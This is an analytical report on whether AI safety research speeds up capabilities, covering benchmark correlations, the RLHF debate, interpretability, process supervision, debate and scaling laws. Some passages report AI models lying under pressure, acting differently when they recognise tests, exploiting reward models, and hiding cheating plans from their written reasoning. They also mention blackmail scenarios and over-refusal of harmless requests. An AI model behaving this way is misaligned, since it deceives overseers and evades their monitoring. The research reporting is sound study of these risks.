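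The same problem affects their verdict on scalable oversight, research on supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. They call GPQA a capability benchmark, which it is when used to test models. But its creators also meant it for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment could succeed or fail however closely GPQA scores correlate with capability.

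### From a correlation to a choice of project

A funder can't learn the effect of one more research project from a correlation across finished models. Suppose a new training method adds 15 points to the truthfulness scores of all five invented models and leaves their capability scores unchanged. The method improves only safety, but the order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 90%. A funder who avoided truthfulness research because of that correlation would have rejected the method.

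Safety research can also create the correlation. Suppose the developers of models C, D and E adopt a safeguard that adds 40 points to resistance against jailbreaks. The scores become 50, 80, 70, 100 and 95, and the correlation with capability rises from 10% to 80%, even though the safeguard did not improve capability. A commenter on the post raised this objection, arguing that more capable models tend to be newer and that newer models may have had more safety work. The commenter added that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

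One author agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not persist in later models or under new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical starting point. The post also describes an ideal in which training makes as many safety properties as possible improve with capability, in which case high correlations would be a sign of success.

The 2024 results are slight evidence of such an effect. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Chat training may have weakened the link by teaching some of the more capable models to refuse.

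A low correlation with capability scores doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve, and to leave the rest to capability researchers.

This advice assumes that the trend will continue and that the property will improve enough before systems become dangerous. If errors per decision fall by half while people delegate ten times as many decisions to AI, there will be five times as many errors. A trend can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse, because they repeated more of the misconceptions in their training data, but later did better. A forecast based on the early models would have got the direction wrong. The paper calls it reasonable to expect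 a similar reversal for sycophancy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed comparing a model with and without a given method, which is closer to what the funder needs. This experiment measures part of s and c, the first section's symbols for the method's gains in safety and capability. It leaves out later uses of the method and what other researchers would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues doubt that the field will keep making such comparisons, because early work on robustness to corrupted images used scores that controlled for capability, but later researchers moved away from them. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design.

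### Repeat measurements in 2025 and 2026

The 26 chat models, which included Llama 2 and Llama 3, are now old. Later studies have tested newer ones, usually with different benchmarks.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They put a model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, then asked it about the same fact three times without that pressure to establish what it believed. They counted a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. So knowledge is the part of truthfulness that rises with capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued. The negative correlation may exaggerate the decline in honesty, because this method can't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, and weaker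 models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the later measurements. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour, where the relationship with capability was strongly negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

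Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a refusal score without any capability gain by making the model more cautious. The balance between safety and capability would appear to improve, but the model would be less helpful to users. In the same study, a shared scoring format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than a shared stated purpose. Some of the correlations in all these studies may therefore come from how researchers scored the answers.

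For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the results depend heavily on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' capability, measured by two knowledge tests, with how reliably they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −44% across 21 models and −16% after newly tested models brought the total to 40. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 8% to 34%. Neither change was statistically clear. In a separate comparison of two agent-safety benchmarks, the paper found an apparent trade-off among seven models, with a correlation of −64%, which vanished among 18.

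*PropensityBench* (2025) and *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) also found little connection between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* covers dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and its safety score had a correlation of about 10% with general capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* covers human rights in everyday life and includes much newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

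| Study | Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ren, Agarwal and colleagues | Honesty under pressure | −60%, using training compute |
| *PropensityBench* | Avoiding dangerous behaviour | About 10% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −44%, then −16% with more models |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | 8%, then 34% with more models |

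The definitions of safety and capability have also shifted. In 2024, Ren and colleagues included Chatbot Arena and GPQA among their safety benchmarks because safety researchers used them. Within two years, *PropensityBench* used Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena, as its measure of capability, and Wang, Han and colleagues used GPQA as one of theirs. Funders therefore shouldn't put much trust in whether a benchmark is labeled safety or capability.

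The later studies also suggest that safe behaviour depends on what developers do. Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict. These findings are encouraging for safety funders, but they don't show which project to fund, or whether the work that made models safer also made them more capable.

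Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that developers of leading models rarely publish results on safety and fairness benchmarks, so outsiders will probably have to collect better data themselves. This requires only modest computing, since Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end chips for their whole study. A funder could pay for similar tests on one model before and after researchers apply a safety method, and would learn more about that method than from another comparison across models.

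## The record of reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best documented example of how other people later use a safety method. Its developers began publishing their expectations for it in 2015, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, has since publicly debated critics who think RLHF did more harm than good.

### How the method works

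Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. A programmer can easily write a rule that rewards points in a video game, but not one that rewards a good summary. People can usually recognise a good summary, so RLHF bases the reward on their judgements. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

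1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

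If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two responses score 2 and 1, for example, there is a predicted 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. Developers usually also penalise the language model for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything people have rated.

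Supervised fine-tuning needs no reward model, and much of the later dispute is about how well ChatGPT would have done with that step alone.

### What people expected before ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. *Efficient feedback*, one of his early posts, proposes training an evaluator to predict people's ratings, then using the evaluator to train a system that answers questions. He expected this to be difficult in practice, and considered the expense of human feedback a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI. He later recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

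That is a recollection, but the first major paper on the method also treats cost as the main problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) call using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive". They instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a reward model on the answers. The reward model cut the human input needed by a factor of about 1,000. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In other robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward, though results on Atari games were more mixed. They put the cost for an Atari game at about $36 of labour at minimum wage and $25 of computing. The doubts about cost were therefore wrong, at least for games and simulated robots.

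Other groups had published work on reinforcement learning from human ratings since at least 2011. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same approach as one from 2012, but they made it work on much harder tasks. They also expected it to make AI more useful. Their opening paragraph says that training systems on hard-to-specify goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They hoped it would eventually let powerful systems serve complex human values.

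Christiano planned to have a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models by the middle of 2018. He also wanted to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. In amplification, people use AI help to judge work they couldn't judge alone. He later said that both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

The first language results were mixed, and few readers would have forecast a mass-market product from them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called learning rewards for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". With 5,000 human comparisons, they got GPT-2 to write in a chosen style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons, and the models mostly copied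 whole sentences. The contractors who judged the summaries preferred them to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the contractors were relying on simple rules of thumb.

By 2021, safety researchers were openly forecasting how their work would affect capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, who recommended more work of this kind, considered the objection that it would speed up AI. Total spending on AI was then about 100 times spending on such alignment work, so she reasoned that each dollar spent on the alignment work would have to attract about $100 of other AI investment to have a proportionally large effect on the pace of AI. She thought this unlikely but warned that exciting demonstrations were more likely than written arguments to attract investors.

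Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post from soon after the release, drew the same lesson, saying that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

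There were safety gains too. When a task required InstructGPT to rely on a given text, it made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it also followed harmful instructions, and wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when a user asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues warned about misuse and about a few organisations controlling the technology, but did not list faster AI progress among the possible harms.

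### The dispute after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early 2023, Christiano published a defence of the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF was a necessary first step because more ambitious methods also train systems on expensive human judgements. In his view, researchers had to get RLHF working before they could build those methods or find out which of its expected failures were real.

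He also argued that the harm was small, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He later added a rough guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years, or perhaps a few days in total (0.3% of four years is about four days). He doubted that a longer delay would have helped much, because he thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once systems were closer to being dangerous.

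Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers publish, replied that ChatGPT's success contradicted this. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also said he had been warning colleagues for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

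Christiano at first thought $10 billion was unreasonable, but the two then found that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside large technology companies. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5% on that definition, which he thought could bring forward human-level general AI by one or two weeks. He estimated one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole.

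Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly to general AI, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as an average one. That multiplier alone raises one or two weeks to between 3 and 10. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. If RLHF was responsible for $5 billion, half of his $10 billion figure, it exceeded Cotra's threshold of $100 per dollar unless the early work cost more than $50 million.

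In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen agrees with Habryka and extends the argument to practical alignment work in general, which he calls "extremely accelerationist". He argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into saying terrible things, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. He thinks Christiano only partly confronts this. But Nielsen is torn about the work, because he also thinks researchers make progress most easily on concrete problems in real systems. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he still held that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities.

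Christiano and Nielsen could both be right, because they are comparing ChatGPT with different alternatives. Without any practical alignment work, which includes supervised fine-tuning, there might have been only chatbots like Tay. If only RLHF had been missing, chatbots would have relied on supervised fine-tuning. Someone deciding whether to fund one method needs to compare it with the next best method, which others would use in its place.

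### Would supervised fine-tuning have been enough?

OpenAI's own experiment is the most direct evidence. The largest InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a supervised baseline, a model of the same size trained only to imitate good answers, so RLHF improved the answers noticeably. But the supervised model was already better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, so RLHF accounted for only part of the improvement over GPT-3. The comparisons also don't measure how many customers a company would lose by offering the worse answers.

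Christiano had seen only modest differences between two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained on answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. However, OpenAI said that its models could differ in their training data as well as their training method, so this comparison doesn't reliably isolate the effect of RLHF. Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. One participant in the discussion had tried text-davinci-002 several times and found ChatGPT much better at conversation.

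Habryka's example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which was often hostile to users. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next best method did not produce a saleable product. The counterargument was that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The Bing chatbot could also search the web, so it differed from ChatGPT in more than its training.

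In a better test, researchers would train copies of one model with each method, spend the same amount on human labour for each, and give both to the public through the same interface. They would have to measure how often each model gives answers that embarrass its owner, as well as the average quality of its answers, because large companies may refuse to release a product over rare but outrageous failures. This test would show how much RLHF adds today, but it would be weaker evidence about 2022, when developers had less experience with either method.

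### How much would have happened anyway

Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, another group might soon have developed it. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and others had also trained a summariser in 2019 on rewards learned from human evaluations. This suggests the idea would have spread without OpenAI's safety researchers, but not that anyone would have scaled it up by 2022. Cotra guessed in 2021 that without Christiano, a human feedback paper as good as his team's 2020 work on summaries would have appeared a year or so later.

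Habryka considered it important that no other capabilities laboratory had its own RLHF programme when ChatGPT came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind isn't clearly independent of OpenAI either, because Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language project with RLHF, moved there. Christiano replied that the OpenAI team he credited with ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka thought the team's leader, John Schulman, cared enough about safety that a forceful argument might have stopped him.

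A commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no net effect. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. Counting only the effect of developing RLHF sooner reduces both the safety gain s and the capability gain c from the first section. If it reduces them by the same proportion, the sign of the differential benefit stays the same. Christiano's defence therefore needs the stronger claim that the early work gave safety research a long head start but brought products forward only slightly.

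Suppose each year of head start for safety research does 1 unit of good, and each year that products arrive sooner does 4 units of harm. The values in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Head start for safety research | Products arrive sooner by | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies would soon have developed RLHF themselves | 3 years | 3 months | +2 |
| Companies would have taken much longer | 3 years | 18 months | −3 |
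| As in the first row, but safety researchers could use only one year of the head start | 1 year | 3 months | 0 |

The last row reflects a concession by Christiano, who had expected debate and similar successors to RLHF to start working on a fairly small version of GPT-3. They needed models about 100 times larger. In the meantime, he says, safety researchers could have worked on methods better suited to small models and waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. He finds this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work. An error in predicting when one method will work can therefore reverse a forecast of whether work on another will be good or bad on net.

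The size of the effect is just as uncertain. The midpoint of Christiano's range for ChatGPT is 2.5 weeks, and Habryka's is 12. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano gave no share, but if he meant something like 10%, RLHF would account for about two days on his figures and six weeks on Habryka's. That 24-fold gap combines a roughly fivefold difference in ChatGPT's estimated impact with a roughly fivefold difference in RLHF's share of it. Better comparisons with supervised fine-tuning would narrow only the second difference.

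### Which forecasts can be scored

| Forecast | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback is too expensive to train AI on (common before 2017, as Christiano recalls) | Result | Wrong |
| A language version will be ready by mid-2018 (Christiano) | Result | Late by a factor of about 2.5 |
| Debate and similar methods will work on small versions of GPT-3 (Christiano) | Result | Wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size |
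| Learning from preferences will extend the reach of machine learning (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) | Use | Right |
| Capabilities researchers should take an interest (*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*) | Use | Right |
| RLHF will remove an obstacle to selling AI (Habryka, by his own account) | Use | Probably right, but the size is disputed |
| Work on RLHF will do more good than harm (Christiano) | Sign | Nobody can score it yet |

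The forecasts of results were the easiest to score, and all three in the table were wrong or late. The sceptics expected too little of the simple method, and Christiano expected too much of its successors. The forecasts of use did better. The harder question was how much commercial value RLHF would add, and nobody seems to have written down a number beforehand. Habryka recalled Christiano saying that a large effect was unlikely because companies would already have been working on RLHF if it were that valuable, but Habryka said he might be misremembering.

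A forecast of the sign of RLHF's net effect depends on what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can observe, and on w, the harm from each unit of capability. Some safety researchers also dispute that RLHF makes AI safer, because they think it teaches deception by rewarding systems for looking good to the people who judge them. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* describes training one powerful model with human feedback on many kinds of task as the most straightforward path to AI that transforms the world. If she is right to forecast that this path would probably end in an AI takeover unless developers take specific precautions, RLHF's largest effect on safety is still to come.

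RLHF is also a single case, and it is well documented because it succeeded, so, like the penicillin story, it can't show how often research has unexpected results.

### RLHF and its successors by 2026

RLHF spread far beyond OpenAI, but human preferences are now only one of several sources of reward. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements replace many of the human ones. For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a reward model, because a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely with such checks, but still used reward models based on preferences to make R1 helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation. Developers in 2026 still appear to combine these methods.

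Before RLHF, reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can calculate. If such rewards produced most of the recent gains in reasoning, RLHF contributed less to dangerous capabilities than ChatGPT's fame suggests. But companies may have learned through RLHF how to run reinforcement learning on large language models. Christiano says the 2019 project required OpenAI to build significant infrastructure for that purpose.

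The methods that researchers hoped would follow RLHF have a mixed record. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from users' feedback and training agents on it, and argued that solving the problems this raises could solve agent alignment. Ouyang and colleagues still described RLHF as a building block for aligning systems more capable than people. By then, OpenAI had used it to train a model to summarise whole books, and people find such summaries hard to check directly. Developers have widely adopted feedback from AI models, which is close to the combination of human and AI judgement that Christiano called for. It also makes training cheaper, so companies had a commercial reason to use it. Debate and full amplification, which would help people supervise systems that know more than they do, have remained mostly research projects.

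## What became of other alignment agendas

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic listed the research it was most excited about: supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to check, mechanistic interpretability, rewarding the process of reasoning instead of its outcome, and understanding how AI systems learn and generalise. Anthropic said a key goal was to "differentially accelerate" this safety work. Each of these agendas now has a few years of results, and for most of them someone recorded early expectations that can be compared with those results.

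### The 2023 debate about publishing interpretability

By 2023 some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which traces a network's behaviour to the computations inside it, worried that their findings would help people build stronger models. Part of the worry came from a new architecture called H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos). Anthropic's researchers had found "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. H3's designers used this copying task to find weaknesses in a kind of network that needs less computation, then changed the design to fix them. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, concern over this architecture helped start the wider debate.

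Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asked whether interpretability findings could increase capabilities faster than alignment. They concluded that it depended on the finding, and that the balance was "often hard to predict in advance". They suggested showing risky findings to a few trusted people first. They knew of only two cases in which interpreting a particular network had led to a capability gain that might not have happened otherwise. But they expected more once the tools improved, because understanding a network better should help people both control it and improve it.

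The researchers they consulted disagreed widely. One, named only as Richard, thought that almost all of the work should be published. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared results only among its members. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, which reduces the danger of advancing capabilities. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the field had so far done little for either capabilities or alignment because its methods didn't yet work well. Another researcher, named only as Lucius, agreed and said that success would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

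Nobody has reached that level, so Lucius's forecast remains untested. In many forecasts about alignment research, the interesting part likewise depends on a success that hasn't happened.

The post about H3, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, made the more definite forecast that H3 would probably not shorten AI timelines much and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The design of Mamba, a better-known successor from late 2023, was tested on a version of the induction-head task, and several open-weight models now mix Mamba layers with conventional ones. The forecast looks roughly right, but nobody outside the companies with the strongest models can confirm it, because those companies don't say what architectures they use.

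Other evidence also suggests that interpretability has helped capabilities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford credits years of study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, with "numerous fundamental improvements". He counts informal analysis that many people wouldn't call interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, an interpretability company. That shows commercial interest, but OpenAI could want the tools for safety, better products or both. Christiano and Habryka estimated RLHF's total effect on AI progress, but nobody seems to have done the same for interpretability.

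### Sparse autoencoders

The clearest failed forecast in interpretability concerned a tool called the sparse autoencoder. At any point in its work, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild x by adding up a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training reduces both the error in rebuilding x and a penalty for using many patterns at once, so most f's are zero. Researchers hoped each pattern would match a concept people could recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice.

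In 2024, scaling this tool to larger models was one of the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals. The team predicted that a classifier built from a few recognisable concepts would work better on unfamiliar inputs than one built from all the raw numbers, because it would have fewer chances to pick up coincidental patterns in the training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw numbers inside the model, was almost perfect even on the new examples. A classifier using a single item from the autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 items could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe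 on the new examples. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team was surprised both that its own method did worse and that such a simple one did so well.

This was one task on one fairly small model, but other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders even at jobs where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early gains kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. It also says they had "really wanted SAEs to win", so bias can't easily explain the result, though the two studies share some authors and aren't fully independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), sparse autoencoders recovered only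 9% of the true features in an artificial test where the researchers knew what those features were.

Google DeepMind's team then changed direction. In 2023 Nanda had written that if researchers remained as bad at interpretability as they were then, they should give up and do something else. Two years later he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field, which would let people reliably understand what an AI is thinking, was probably dead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in a 2025 essay. He thought researchers might succeed before models reached "an overwhelming level of power", and he set a target of 2027, which hasn't arrived yet, for tools that could reliably detect most problems in a model.

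Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, says the team learned little about its main question in its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders. The team measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations without knowing what accuracy would make them useful. It now starts from a safety problem in a current model and tries the simplest method first.

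Its main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time on alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts and extracted a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, known as steering. Interpretability researchers had therefore produced something valuable for safety, but not with the tool the field had invested in most.

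Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisit that choice and report that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In their tests, neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Using neurons, Shone and Dunlap further found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. This casts doubt on unlearning, another safety agenda, whose own tests had suggested that the knowledge was gone.

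### Checking reasoning step by step

In May 2023 OpenAI made an unusually direct forecast about both safety and capability. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al.) compared two ways of evaluating a model's answers to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision is based only on the final answer, so it can reward a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Process supervision evaluates each step. The paper's process-based scoring model multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them is at 30% instead, the score is 0.25.

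The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and had each judge choose one. The process-based judge chose a correct solution on 78.2% of problems, and the outcome-based judge on 72.4%. The researchers concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that developers would gain performance by adopting the safer method. They considered it safer because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. They hoped that the performance gain would lead to wider use, but warned that the results might not extend beyond mathematics.

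Models that reason at length did become central to AI progress, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. But OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to show whether its training rewarded individual steps. DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by checking final answers, and listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct, and the model they were training learned to exploit the reward model. The 2023 forecast that step-by-step rewards would be better therefore held in its own experiment but not for the best-documented training method that followed.

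The safety argument also became more complicated. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing down the plan. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, because people may need to read it to catch misbehaviour. This doesn't fully reverse OpenAI's 2023 claim, since checking whether a step of algebra is correct differs from punishing a suspicious thought. But both methods train a model to reason in ways a judge approves of, which OpenAI had counted as a benefit and its own researchers now described as a possible source of harm.

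The original forecast for step-by-step checking included better performance, so its use in capability research was not a surprise. Whether it made the world safer depends on how much it contributed to o1 and its successors, which outsiders can't determine.

### Debate and other ways to supervise stronger systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so that a judge could reach the truth on questions too hard to settle alone. They supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single argument, and problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, by hearing two perfect debaters.

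"AI safety via debate" reported an experiment with a weak image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% when two debaters took turns choosing them. The paper left the important question, whether debate works with people and language, for later research.

Later research had mixed results. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can give a long argument containing an error that the honest debater may be unable to find. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they could not read in full. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results on the same kind of task with stronger language models as debaters. People answered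 correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one.

In those experiments, the judges were weaker than the debaters mainly because only the debaters had read the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried tasks without such an information gap and found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. In a 2025 study of oversight games, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that an overseer would succeed 52% of the time in debate against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%. In a game about finding backdoors in code, the estimate was 10%. Irving and others have also proposed new debate rules meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, but so far the support for them is mostly mathematical.

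In 2024, Delaney and colleagues judged that debate was too early in its development to help with deployed systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still listed this kind of oversight among the alignment tasks whose results are hard to check.

The 2018 paper gave no date or level of performance by which debate should have worked, so the mixed results neither confirm nor refute it. Christiano had more specifically expected debate to work on small versions of GPT-3, but it did not.

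### Scaling laws and capability tests

Some safety researchers measure AI capabilities so that people can prepare for them. The best-known measurements are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the most influential ones in January 2020, when they were connected with OpenAI. They found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls with its number of parameters N roughly as

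L ∝ N^−0.076

as long as data and computing are not the limit. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. The rule held over several orders of magnitude, so developers could predict what a larger model would gain before paying for it.

Chris Olah, a founder of Anthropic, later said that Amodei's safety team at OpenAI did this work partly because forecasting AI trends would lead people to take the team, and safety, seriously. Amodei said that building larger models also served safety, because the existing ones weren't clever enough for RLHF. In its 2023 account of its views, Anthropic says that the same people led the training of GPT-3, and that the scaling results were part of the justification. So the researchers who measured the trend for safety reasons were among the first to use it to make AI more capable.

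The main forecast, that larger models would keep improving predictably, was right. Kaplan and colleagues were less accurate about how to divide computing between model size and data. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, to about 3.2 times their previous size. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size.

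People disagree about whether the effect was positive or negative, for the same reasons as with RLHF. Researchers at Baidu had published similar power laws in 2017, so the regularity was already known. But nobody had acted on it at the scale of GPT-3, and a clear public formula may have persuaded other companies to spend more. On the other hand, governments and safety researchers use these trends to anticipate dangerous systems.

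Capability tests raise a similar worry, because a score gives developers something to improve. The clearest case of an unplanned use is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023 for oversight experiments. Kenton and colleagues used it in their debate experiments, but most people know it as a measure of capability. Less than a year after GPQA came out, OpenAI announced o1 and used the test to show that the model could outscore experts with doctorates. That doesn't prove that GPQA made any model better, since developers already had plenty of other benchmarks and might have made the same progress without it.

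### What alignment training carries over

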